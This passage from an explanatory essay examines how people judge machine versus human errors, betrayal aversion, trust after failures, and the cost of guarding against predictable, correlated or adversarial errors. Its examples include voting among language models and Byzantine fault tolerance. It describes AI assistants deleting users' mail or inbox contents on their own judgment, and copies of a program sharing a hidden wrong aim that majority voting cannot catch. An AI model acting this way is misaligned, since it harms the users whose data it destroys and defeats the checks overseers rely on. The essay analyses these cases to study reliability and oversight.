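A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose harm and intention are each rated from 0 to 10. Suppose also that the wrongness of a human's act is harm × intention ÷ 10, while the wrongness of a machine's act is half the harm. If the harm is 8, the machine's act scores 4 whatever its apparent intention. The human's act scores 0.8 if it was an accident (intention 1) and 7.2 if it was deliberate (intention 9). People would therefore judge the machine more harshly than the human for an accident and more leniently for deliberate harm.

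This rule fits how people used Kormylo's algorithm and lent money to Alarcon's robot. It doesn't fit the ratings of Kox's robot, because how much goodwill people saw in it depended heavily on the explanation it gave. If the rule always held, people wouldn't mind whether a tool's failure looked chosen. A mail assistant that deleted their messages would seem equally bad whether it cited Rule 14 or wrote "I decided".

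One possible reason is that the machines in most of Hidalgo's scenarios seemed to intend little. If nearly all ratings of the machines' intention were low, we could learn little from a model based on them about how people react when a machine announces that it made a choice, as Kox's robot did. People can also blame a machine without relying on it less.

Hidalgo also found that participants were less forgiving of machines than of humans when the harm was accidental, especially when somebody was physically hurt. People may prefer a tool that fails by accident to one that seems to fail on purpose, but they may still be less patient with either than with a person who made an accidental mistake.

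### Disliking a tool and refusing to use it

The preference for mechanical errors is best supported as a claim about what people think of a machine. If a machine makes clear that it knowingly put something else ahead of the user, people like it less and doubt its goodwill more than if it had reported a fault. They may also say they are less willing to work with it. There is much less evidence that they demand better odds from it or use it less, as Kormylo's participants did with the human adviser.

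Many users would therefore probably resent the mail assistant that writes "I decided" but keep using it almost as much as the one with Rule 14. Estimates from human trust games of how much betrayal matters to people may be too high for most tools.

The overestimate may be smaller for AI agents that talk. Kormylo's algorithm never gave reasons, whereas agents such as OpenClaw describe their failures in the first person, much as Kox's robot did. A direct test would give people a talking agent with a known failure rate, put their own files at stake, vary only the agent's explanation, and record whether they kept using it. None of these experiments did all of this. The test would also have to check that people saw the failure as a choice, since Kormylo's participants apparently did not see the algorithm's over-investing as a betrayal.

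## Why a rare disaster can outweigh a better average

People can reject a tool over a failure that nobody sees as a decision. In an air bag experiment that Koehler and Gershoff published in 2003, about two thirds of participants preferred an air bag with a 2% risk of death to one with a 1% risk plus a 0.01% chance that the bag itself would kill them.

Out of 10,000 drivers in serious accidents, 200 would die with the first air bag and 101 with the second, one of them killed by the bag. Choosing the first prevents one death from an air bag but allows 100 more deaths from crashes. When the researchers offered a plain choice between a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk, people took the lower one, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain a preference for the first air bag.

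The rejected air bag was also safer than real ones had been. According to Mudgett, air bags in the 1990s killed one person for every thirty they saved. The one in the experiment would have killed one for every hundred extra lives it saved.

Koehler and Gershoff call this kind of failure a safety-product betrayal, because the product causes the harm that people bought it to prevent. The Skeptical OB's *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* (2011) describes a version with smoke alarms. The better alarm cut the risk of dying in a night-time fire from 2% to 1%, but its wiring sometimes started fires, which added 0.01%. Most people still preferred an apartment with the other alarm.

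### What weakens the reaction

*Safety First?* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) reports five later studies, which found that people chose the safer product more often when something dampened their emotional response, such as presenting the betrayal as an omission instead of an action, adding positive images, or showing the risks visually. People also chose the safer product more often for somebody else than for themselves. According to ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds*, people who scored high for intuitive thinking were the most likely to avoid the safer product.

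A Newsday column describes a comparison in which researchers attributed the extra 0.01% risk to other factors that might make the air bag deploy with more force, rather than to the air bag itself. Most people then chose the safer car. The size of the risk was the same, so people seem to have objected mainly to the air bag being the cause.

Showing people the odds clearly can also help. *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* describes a randomised experiment with 1,052 people, some of whom had to scroll through a million dots, one of them red, to see how rare a side effect was. Such displays reduced concern. Some of the fear of rare harms may therefore come from not grasping how unlikely they are, which is easier to correct than a dislike of betrayal.

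Alsharawy, Dwibedi and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion*, tested whether the source of a betrayal matters. In March 2021 they gave hypothetical vaccination scenarios to 888 people in the United States. Over a third showed betrayal aversion, which reduced acceptance of the vaccine by 8% to 26%, depending on the source. Acceptance fell most when the scenario attributed the risk to scientists or the government.

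This suggests that a mechanical harm becomes harder to accept when people can link it to an institution they relied on, much as the owner of a faulty printer may blame the company. A persuasive message that otherwise worked did not reduce betrayal aversion. However, the experiment measured what people said about imagined vaccines, and Alsharawy and colleagues found that most participants were not betrayal averse.

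### The same defect before and after it does harm

When people risk their own money and know the odds, the aversion can disappear. In *The Specific Consumer Expectations Test for Product Defects*, Masterman and Viscusi (2020) gave 128 students $15 each to buy imaginary car parts. For each of five products, students could pay $1 for a safe version or less for one with a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of a defect. A defect cost them between $1.25 and $1.75.

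Some defects worked against the product's purpose, such as an air bag that fired shrapnel at the driver. Others were unrelated to it, such as faulty wiring that kept a warning light on. Students bought the risky version 40.1% of the time when the defect worked against the product's purpose and 43.5% of the time when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then described a company that had sold products with the same defect and asked students how much to fine it. The average fine was $4,420 for defects that defeated the product's purpose and $2,711 for other defects, although the company had already compensated its customers. Students were also much more likely to call the first kind severe, even though both kinds cost customers the same amount.

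We therefore can't infer from people's anger after a failure how much they would have paid to avoid the risk. But more than harm changed between the two stages. The students knew about the risk when they were shopping, whereas the company's customers did not, so the fines may partly reflect anger that the customers weren't told. A 10% chance of losing $1.75 is also very different from a 0.01% chance of death. The experiment limits how far we can generalise from the air bags, but it doesn't show that people would accept a rare lethal defect as calmly as a faulty warning light.

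### Small chances that count for more

Rare disasters can also weigh heavily even without betrayal, because people often act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. Economists have traditionally modelled choice with expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome to a person by its probability. According to *Rediscovering risk*, this is a good account of how people should decide, but decades of research have shown that it describes their actual decisions poorly. The main alternative is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed.

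Prospect theory replaces each probability *p* with a decision weight *w*(*p*). In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version, the weight for a loss is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.69.

If γ were 1, every weight would equal its probability. With γ at 0.69, small probabilities get more weight than their actual value and large ones get less. A 1% chance of a loss has a weight of about 4%, while a 50% chance has a weight of about 45%.

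Suppose that tool A fails in 2% of uses, with a loss of 1 each time, and tool B fails in 0.1% of uses, with a loss of 15 each time. Tool B has the lower expected loss per use, at 0.001 × 15 = 0.015 compared with 0.02 × 1 = 0.020. But the formula gives a 2% chance a weight of 0.062, about three times the real probability, and a 0.1% chance a weight of 0.0084, more than eight times the real probability. Multiplying these weights by the losses gives a weighted loss of about 0.06 for tool A and 0.13 for tool B. A user who weights chances this way will choose tool A, although its average loss is higher.

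In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a loss of *x* feels like *x*^0.88, so large losses feel somewhat smaller than their size suggests. A loss of 15, for example, feels like about 10.8. This narrows the difference between the tools but does not reverse it.

| How the user counts | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Real probabilities and costs | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Weighted probabilities, real costs | 0.062 | 0.126 |
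| Weighted probabilities, felt costs | 0.062 | 0.091 |

By expected loss, tool B is the better choice until the loss from its disaster reaches 20. With weighted probabilities and actual losses, that threshold falls to about 7.4. If the loss is between these two figures, a user who follows the weights will give up the tool that does less harm on average. The weights are only rough, because Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to choices about money at probabilities of 1% and above. At 1 in 1,000, people may instead treat the chance as zero.

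Probability weighting can't explain the air bag choice on its own. The formula turns the 2% risk of the first air bag into 6.2%. Even if people weight the two risks of the second air bag separately, these become 4.0% and 0.17%, or about 4.1% in total, so the second air bag still looks better. For people to be indifferent between the two air bags, being killed by the bag would have to seem about 13 times as bad as being killed by the crash, or 100 times as bad without weighting. Weighting makes the choice easier to understand, but people must also have minded how the death came about, as the comparison in Newsday suggests.

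### What users learn from experience

The comparison of tools A and B assumes that users know the odds, as they would if they had read that a tool destroys files once in 1,000 uses. But most people learn about their tools by using them. Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who learn about gambles from experience behave as if rare events were less likely than they are, which is the opposite of what the weighting formula predicts.

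Much of this may come from arithmetic. If a tool fails in 1% of uses, the chance of seeing no failure in 50 uses is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so most users would have no personal reason to think that it ever fails. Tool B's risk is even harder to notice. After 50 uses, 95% of its users will have seen nothing go wrong, compared with 36% of tool A's users. Anyone judging by experience alone will probably prefer tool B, and in this case they will be right, though they won't know what they are risking.

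Fifty uses without a failure are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. A tool that fails in 5% of uses still has about a 1 in 13 chance of working 50 times in a row.

The 5% of users who do see tool B's disaster overestimate how often it fails, because one failure in 50 uses looks like a rate of 2%, which is 20 times the real one. Small samples can make most users too confident and a few too frightened, even if they all have the same attitude to risk and reason from what they have seen.

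This helps to explain why the same users can be complacent before a disaster and reject the tool after it. Before the disaster, they have never experienced one, so the possibility barely affects their decisions. Afterwards, disasters are overrepresented in their experience. They can also now picture a disaster when they think about the next use, so they may suddenly give too much weight to a chance they had treated as zero.

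Summer Yue's weeks with a toy inbox fit the first half of this pattern. More sessions with it might not have helped her, because it was apparently too small to trigger compaction. Experience may not prepare people for a disaster that depends on conditions they haven't encountered.

Most users learn about other people's disasters through descriptions. Someone who reads about Yue's inbox learns how bad the failure was but not how many sessions ended without one. Such a news story may make the risk seem large to readers who have never had a problem, while users who haven't seen it remain complacent.

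### Losing trust faster than gaining it

Even an ordinary failure reduces trust more than a success increases it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured this in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* by giving 75 people a memory task. In each of 40 trials, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before. An automated aid then recommended one of the two, and participants could change their choice before learning whether it was right. They rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100 after every trial. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

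| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Earlier experiments had found the same asymmetry with only one or two failures, so surprise could have explained it. Yang and colleagues found that it persisted when the aid failed in 12 of the 40 trials.

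Even a sensible user would lose more trust after a failure than they gained after a success, so the asymmetry need not be a bias. Such a user might keep a running estimate of how often the aid is right, and move it the same small fraction of the way towards 100% after a success or towards 0% after a failure. An estimate of 90% is 10 points from 100% and 90 points from 0%, so a failure moves it nine times as far as a success. At 80% a failure moves it four times as far, and at 70% a little over twice as far. Participants' trust fell roughly three times as far after a failure as it rose after a success, which is a smaller difference than the running estimate would produce for the more reliable aids.

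The failures also didn't prevent people from trusting a good aid. Trust changed through many small losses and gains, and after the last trial it was higher on average in the groups with more reliable aids: 57 in the group whose aid was right 70% of the time, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group.

The harm done by a failure also mattered. When participants had first chosen the right picture, the aid lost 5.0 points if they followed its bad advice and 3.7 if they ignored it, though the advice was equally wrong in both cases. If users are similarly lenient with other tools, they will learn too little from near misses. For example, someone who happens to stop an agent just before it deletes their files has learned almost as much about the agent as someone who stops it too late, but may go on trusting it more.

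All the failures in this experiment were small, so it can't show how far trust falls after a disaster. Measuring that would require a second experiment that kept the failure rate the same and varied how severe the failures were.

### Leaving an algorithm that does better

Algorithm aversion is harder to defend than the drop in trust. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people may avoid an algorithm even after seeing it forecast better than a person. For a user who has seen both perform, the algorithm's errors are no reason to choose a person who makes larger ones. The running estimate can't justify this choice either, because it would also have to fall after the person's errors.

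Ordinary users seldom see such a fair comparison. Someone whose mail assistant wipes their inbox remembers that failure clearly, but may have no record of the important messages they have deleted by hand over the years. Abandoning the assistant may be a reasonable mistake, and it is easier to excuse than choosing the worse forecaster after seeing both records.

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) explain the rejection of algorithms in a way that conflicts with the idea that people fear the worst case above all. They argue that people in uncertain situations have diminishing sensitivity to error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one seems larger than the difference between a bad forecast and a slightly worse one. People would then favour the method with the better chance of being almost exactly right, even if it sometimes misses by a lot.

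Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are always wrong by 4 units, while a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and wrong by 10 units the other half. The human's average error is larger (5 units versus 4), and so is the human's worst error (10 versus 4). But if an error feels as bad as the square root of its size, the algorithm's errors each feel like 2, while the human's feel like about 1.6 on average. Someone who feels errors this way chooses the human for the chance of a perfect forecast, despite the larger misses.

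The same sensitivity would reverse the choice between the two tools. With weighted probabilities, tool A still scores 0.062, but a disaster with a harm of 15 feels like only 3.9, so tool B's score falls to 0.033. People exaggerate small chances, but they may also fail to distinguish fully between large harms and small ones, so whether a rare disaster outweighs a better average depends on how strong each tendency is.

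People are probably more tolerant of large errors when errors differ only in degree. A sales forecast that is wrong by 10,000 units may be about as useless as one that is wrong by 9,000. They seem less likely to be tolerant when the worst error is of another kind, such as a death or the permanent loss of files. People can fear rare disasters and also tolerate large forecasting errors, so we may learn little about one type of task from results on the other.

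### When an accident is evidence

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studied how people perceive risk, defended strong reactions to rare accidents. He argued that an accident can be evidence of future danger, so people aren't necessarily irrational, as critics claim, when an accident that killed few people leads to years of public opposition. People may learn little about future crashes from a train crash that kills many, because they already understand trains. But a smaller accident in a poorly understood system, such as a new type of reactor, may be a sign of dangers that nobody had considered.

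One accident can sharply raise a user's estimate of a tool's risk. Suppose a new tool has a 5% chance of containing a hidden flaw that makes it destroy files once in 100 uses, and that it otherwise destroys them once in 10,000. The user should expect about one disaster in 1,700 uses. If the next use ends in disaster, the probability of the flaw rises to 84%, and the user should then expect about one disaster in 120 uses. Giving up the tool may be a sensible response.

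A disaster with a familiar tool causes the same loss as one with a new tool, but it gives users much less reason to think the tool is flawed. If long experience has reduced the chance of such a flaw to 1 in 10,000, the disaster raises it to only about 1%. The expected rate of disasters roughly doubles, from one in 9,900 uses to one in 5,000.

Slovic's argument applies only to accidents that people didn't expect, so it can't justify the air bag choice, where the researchers told participants exactly how often the bag would kill. Koehler and Gershoff (2005) defend that choice differently in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought that people were misapplying a moral rule that works well between human beings. Koehler and Gershoff reply that a betrayal causes harm beyond the death itself. When an air bag kills a driver who would have survived without it, family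 and friends may lose confidence in car makers and safety agencies, and feel less safe in general. A person may reasonably accept some extra risk to prevent these harms.

This defence can become circular. If betrayal shakes people's confidence only because they are so averse to it, the loss of confidence can't be used to show that the aversion is reasonable. The car buyer also bears all of the extra risk, while much of the damage to public confidence falls on other people. To justify choosing the first air bag, the wider harm would have to make one death by air bag as bad as 100 deaths in crashes. Koehler and Gershoff themselves say that it would be unreasonable to avoid betrayal whatever the consequences.

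The defence is more convincing for tools A and B, where a much smaller additional harm is enough to change which tool is better. The harm from tool B's disaster is set at 15, and tool B becomes the worse choice if the true harm is more than 20. Spending days checking everything else the tool has touched, or giving up other tools that work well, could easily add another 5. If the figure of 15 left out these effects, the user who prefers tool A may have judged the harm more accurately than the person who calculated it.

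Self-driving cars show how hard it is to tell a sensible demand for safety from an excessive one. Woods, in *Robophobia*, cites a study suggesting that people won't accept these cars until they are 90% safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars had half the death rate of human drivers and could replace all of them, waiting for the 90% standard would lead to about 20,000 avoidable deaths a year.

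Woods regards such demands as a bias against machines and gives the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The governor stopped the company's tests, but made no comparable change in response to the 1,010 deaths on the state's roads that year in crashes with human drivers.

Slovic's argument suggests a reason for treating a death involving a self-driving car differently from one in an ordinary crash. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles and a test fleet has driven 3 million. If the fleet were as safe as human drivers, the chance of a death over that distance would be only about 3%. A death is therefore a serious warning about the fleet, whereas people learn little new about human drivers from another thousand deaths in ordinary crashes. A software fault may also be present in every car in the fleet. But the Uber car had a human test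 driver who failed to intervene, and the police said that no driver could have avoided the crash, so this death was weaker evidence against the software than the mileage alone suggests.

Statistics on minor crashes don't establish how safe such cars are either. Woods reports that Tesla counted one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driver-assistance features on, compared with one per 492,000 miles for American driving as a whole. If drivers mostly use the features on easy roads, the easier driving could explain much of that sevenfold difference.

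These figures are several years old, and attitudes may have changed as more people have ridden in self-driving cars. The standard should also change as the evidence grows. Requiring a car to seem 90% safer could be a sensible precaution when a fleet has driven only a few million miles and its death rate is still very uncertain. After several billion miles, when the rate is well established, the same requirement would mostly keep people in more dangerous cars.

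## What it costs to guard against each kind of error

Passengers can't do much about a fault in a self-driving car, but users of many other tools can check the output before relying on it. Checking takes much less time if they know where errors are likely. A tool that makes more errors can therefore take less time to use if those errors are predictable, even for somebody who doesn't care what the errors look like and doesn't exaggerate small probabilities.

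Suppose two programs each read 1,000 invoices. Program A misreads 50, all of them among the 100 handwritten invoices. Program B misreads only 10, but nothing about those 10 would help a user predict the errors. Checking an invoice costs 1 and catches any error, while a missed error costs 50.

Program A makes five times as many errors as Program B but costs a fifth as much to use. Its user checks only the handwritten invoices, which costs 100 and catches every error. Program B's user can either check nothing and lose 500 (10 errors at 50 each) or check every invoice for 1,000.

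If correcting an error costs nothing extra, program A costs 100 however many handwritten invoices it misreads, because the user checks them all anyway. If each correction costs *r*, program A's 50 errors bring the total to 100 + 50*r*, which is less than 500 as long as *r* is below 8.

### The break-even point

Let *c* be the cost of a check, *L* the cost of a missed error, *s* the share of items in program A's error-prone class, and *e* program B's error rate. Per item, program A costs *sc* and program B costs *eL* without checks. Program A is cheaper when

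*sc* < *eL*, that is, when *L*/*c* > *s*/*e* = 0.10/0.01 = 10.

So program A is the better choice once a missed error costs more than 10 checks. Checking all of program B's output doesn't change this, because that always costs ten times as much as checking the handwritten invoices.

| Cost of a missed error | Program A's lowest cost | Program B's lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 (no checks) | 10 (no checks) |
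| 5 | 100 (check handwritten) | 50 (no checks) |
| 10 | 100 (check handwritten) | 100 (no checks) |
| 50 | 100 (check handwritten) | 500 (no checks) |
| 100 or more | 100 (check handwritten) | 1,000 (check everything) |

Program B's user gains nothing from checking only some of the invoices, because every check has the same cost and the same average saving. When a missed error costs 50, each check saves an average of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 and costs 1, so no invoice is worth checking. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes a similar rule that the quality-control expert W. E. Deming proposed in 1986, in which the point for switching from inspecting nothing to inspecting everything depends on a ratio of costs.

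Here the ratio is 1/50, so any group of invoices with an error rate above 2% is worth checking. Program A has an error rate of 50% on handwritten invoices and makes no errors on the others, while program B has a rate of 1% on all invoices. In the game with Marvin, the threshold was 20%.

The example is about predictability, not purpose. If program A misread the handwritten invoices because its maker wanted to sell a better version, checking them would take the same amount of work.

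### When users don't know where to look

Program A's advantage depends on the user knowing where it makes errors. A user who doesn't know that handwriting is the problem must either check everything, at a cost of 1,000, or accept 50 errors, at a cost of 2,500, and would be better off with program B.

Program A may still be the better choice if the user has only partial knowledge of its errors. When the checks cost 100 in total and each missed error costs 50, program A remains cheaper than program B if the user misses fewer than 8 of its 50 errors. But if the user misses 10 or more, program A lets through at least as many errors as program B makes, so raising the cost of an error can no longer make program A the better choice.

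Learning the boundary also costs money. Suppose program A's user checks all of the first 1,000 invoices to find the boundary. That costs 500 more than using program B without checks. The user then saves 400 on every further 1,000 invoices, and so recovers the extra 500 after another 1,250 invoices. If an update moves the boundary before then, the user loses money.

A sensible guess about the boundary can be wrong. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 language models on 1,042 legal questions. The models were most reliable on questions of medium complexity, so a lawyer who checked only the answers to the hardest questions would miss many errors on easy ones. It would be better to check every law or ruling that a model cites. Like program A's handwritten invoices, citations are easy to recognise and often wrong, with only about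 half correct in this study, but this check would still miss errors elsewhere in the answers.

### When checks miss errors

Suppose that each check has a 5% chance of missing an error. Program A's user makes 100 checks and lets through 2.5 errors on average, for a total of 100 + 2.5 × 50 = 225, which is still well below 500.

The result reverses when missed errors are very expensive. Checking everything from program B leaves only 0.5 errors on average, because B makes fewer errors to begin with. Program A then costs 100 + 2.5*L* and program B costs 1,000 + 0.5*L*, so program B is cheaper once a missed error costs more than 450.

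This calculation probably makes program B look better than it is, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The error rate is also 50% among program A's handwritten invoices and 1% among program B's invoices. If program B's user misses 20% of errors instead of 5%, two errors get through, and program B becomes cheaper only when a missed error costs more than 1,800. The size of the effect may differ for invoices, because looking for a weapon in an X-ray image is quite different from comparing two numbers.

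Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of rare ones to wandering attention. Just making people wait before they answer does not solve the problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried a method that worked better. People searching for a letter T among Ls found it more often when the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained a T and showed them where it was. This helped most when the extra targets closely matched the real ones. To help program B's user this way, someone would have to plant realistic errors without knowing what the real ones have in common.

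Program A's user could also have a second person check the handwritten invoices for another 100. If that person independently misses 5% of the remaining errors, an average of 0.125 errors get through. But if both people overlook the same badly written digits, the second check doesn't help. Becker and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether using two searchers reduces people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

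### Copies that fail separately or together

Users can also run several copies of a program and accept the majority answer. If three copies each fail 1% of the time, independently of each other, the chance that at least two fail on the same item is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%.

Even two independent copies of program B would solve most of its problem, because their disagreements would warn the user of possible errors, which a single copy does not do. The copies would disagree on about 20 of the 1,000 invoices, and the user could check only those. Both would misread the same invoice about once in 10,000, which adds an average loss of at most 5 per 1,000 invoices. The total would be about 25, plus the cost of running the second copy, compared with 100 for program A.

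This works only if the copies' errors are independent. If program B's errors come from a wrong aim that all three copies share, such as inflating certain suppliers' totals, the copies will make the same errors on the same invoices. The majority result will still be wrong 1% of the time, and their outputs will never differ.

If three computers use the same bad reading from a faulty radar, a vote among them can't correct it. For this reason, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease recommend that a missile defence system have several radars as well as several computers.

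Running a language model several times is an easy way to get extra answers, but those answers are far from independent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to approve or reject items such as factual claims and computer programs. When the same model judged an item repeatedly, it usually made the same errors, and taking the majority of three runs hardly helped. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models vote on people's behalf and found that Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of voters, and that five runs represented the worst-served group no better than one run did.

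Combining different models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, the panel was therefore worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

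All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Choosing better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more errors.

Li and Hai also calculate how far voting can reduce errors. In their model, each voter is right with probability *p*, and the voters' underlying judgements have a correlation of *ρ*. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches

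Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In their data, *ρ* averaged about 0.6 for open models from different families. If programs that are each right 99% of the time had the same correlation, the limit would be about 0.13%. An unlimited number of them would make over four times as many errors as three independent programs. The correlation comes from other tasks, so this is only an illustration.

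Some shared causes of error don't set such a limit. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that a majority vote with enough voters will still find the right answer if the shared cause makes voters less reliable but leaves each of them more likely to be right than wrong. If the shared cause makes them more likely to be wrong, as a shared wrong aim does on every item it affects, adding voters only strengthens the wrong majority.

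Users can also require more than a simple majority of the models to approve an item when approving a bad one would cause large losses. In Li and Hai's tests, setting the required number of votes according to the losses from each kind of error reduced total losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Accounting for errors the models share saved roughly another 3% of the original loss.

### Bad luck and an intelligent opponent

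Guarding against a person who wants the system to fail is harder still. *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham, contrasts "Murphy's computer", which fails by bad luck, with "Satan's", which an opponent controls. The answers from Satan's computer are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

One example is a large British bank whose cash machines could work without contacting its main computers. Each card carried an encrypted PIN, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's and used his own PIN to take that person's money. He taught others the trick, and the bank eventually had to process all withdrawals online.

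Wear on a card would almost never change one valid account number into another, so the bank could have run these machines for years without an accident revealing the flaw. A low rate of accidental failures was therefore no evidence that the system could withstand a thief. Schneier writes in the foreword to *Security Engineering* (2001) that an opponent repeatedly tries to cause the worst possible failure, whereas an unlikely accident seldom recurs.

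An opponent can also do much more harm with the same number of errors. Suppose that misreading an invoice costs 10 for 990 invoices and 4,010 for the other 10. The average is still 50, so program B's 10 random errors would cost 500 on average. A thief who controlled the program and could alter 10 invoices would choose the 10 expensive ones, which would cost 40,100.

Checking those 10 invoices would cost only 10, but a thief who knew about the checks could alter other invoices instead. Program A's errors stay among the handwritten invoices whether or not anybody checks them. Random checks are harder for a thief to avoid. If the user checks a random 10% of invoices, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 10 alterations, and one may be enough to expose the thief. Partial checks can therefore make sense against a thief, but they waste money on program B's random errors, because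 finding one error doesn't help the user find the next.

It is also hard to know when a system is safe from an opponent. The security protocols that Anderson and Needham discuss are only about two to five messages long, yet one serious flaw went unnoticed for 12 years, and another, in a protocol that Needham had helped to design, went unnoticed for 17.

Failures that someone causes deliberately often start with an ordinary mistake. Anderson and Needham report that most security failures in banking systems and utility meters came from people exploiting blunders in design or management. In one prepaid electricity system, the designers protected the amount of credit on a token but not the price per unit, so people could make tokens with a tiny unit price that kept a meter running almost forever.

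### Machines that stop and machines that may do anything

Distributed computing, the study of computers that work together over a network, gives a more exact measure of the extra protection needed. Suppose several machines must agree on a value, such as whether a payment went through, even though some are faulty. A faulty machine is easiest to handle if it works correctly until it stops for good. The hardest kind may do anything, including sending different messages to different machines.

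In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed that a group of three machines can't cope with one faulty member if it can send the others conflicting information. Engineers had assumed that three machines were enough. Their later paper on the Byzantine generals illustrates the problem with a commander and two lieutenants, any one of whom may be a traitor. The first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second says he was told to retreat. The first can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave them different orders. With a third lieutenant, they can compare reports and follow the majority.

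Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), worked out how many machines are needed to reach agreement when some are faulty and the network is only partially synchronous. In one version of such a network, messages may arrive late or not at all for an unknown period, after which they arrive within a known time. With *f* faulty machines, agreement requires at least 2*f* + 1 machines in total if the faulty ones only stop, and at least 3*f* + 1 if they may behave arbitrarily.

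These numbers come from a counting argument. With *n* machines, a machine can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, because the other *f* may have stopped. Any two groups of *n* − *f* machines have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common. If faulty machines only stop, one common member is enough to keep the groups from reaching different decisions, because it won't support both. This requires *n* − 2*f* ≥ 1, or *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1. If faulty machines can lie, all *f* of them might belong to both groups and support both decisions. The groups then need at least *f* + 1 common members to be sure of including an honest one, so *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

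Tolerating one faulty machine therefore requires three machines in total if the faulty one can only stop, and four if it may do anything. For ten faulty machines, the totals are 21 and 31. Dwork and colleagues found that in this kind of network, even signatures that no other machine can forge don't reduce the higher number.

A machine can behave arbitrarily by accident. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a weak electrical signal that some computers read as 0 and others as 1, which can confuse them just as a liar would. But protection can be much simpler if it only has to guard against accidents. One of their methods signs a message by multiplying it by a secret number and keeping the remainder after division by a large number *P*. A random malfunction has about a 1 in *P* chance of producing the right signature. A malicious machine could forge signatures much more reliably, because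 the number it uses to check another machine's signatures also lets it work out the secret, so stopping it would require real cryptography.

They conclude that the only way to reduce the resources needed for protection is to make assumptions about how machines will fail. A tool that reliably stops when something goes wrong makes such an assumption safe, so guarding against its errors takes fewer resources. Both formulas hold only if no more than *f* machines are faulty. If every machine runs the same program with the same wrong aim, they are all faulty, and adding more won't help.

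### Faults that only look purposeful

The effort needed to guard against errors depends on how the faults behave, not how they look. Suppose two mail assistants fail equally often and do the same harm, and each copy of either one fails independently of the others. The assistant that writes "I decided these were not worth keeping" then needs no more checking than the one that cites Rule 14. An error that looks mechanical can take more effort to guard against if every copy of the software makes it.

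A user who can't see inside a tool may still have reason to pay for extra protection. Suppose there is a 3% chance that three copies share a wrong aim that makes them all fail together on 1% of items, and that otherwise they fail independently. The majority's overall failure rate is then

0.03 × 1% + 0.97 × 0.03% ≈ 0.06%,

about twice the rate for copies that are certain to be independent. Even a slight suspicion can therefore matter, but the appearance of an error justifies more suspicion only if it is evidence of a shared aim. If assistants with and without such an aim are equally likely to write "I decided", the message leaves the probability at 3% and gives the user no reason to pay for more protection.

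## Whether the errors of current AI systems are random or purposeful

A single message such as "I decided" is poor evidence that a system has an aim, but the overall pattern of its errors can be better evidence. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argued that language models' errors follow no pattern that people would recognise.

They write that people tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge. These mistakes cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. That person will often admit to not knowing calculus. Language models make mistakes "at seemingly random times" and on all kinds of topics, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to suggest that cabbages eat goats. It also sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

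If both claims are true, users can't learn where a model tends to make errors, and they get no warning when it makes one. Schneier and Sanders qualified their argument by noting that small changes in wording alter people's answers to opinion polls as well as models' answers to questions, and that models may resemble people in losing track of the middle of a long document.

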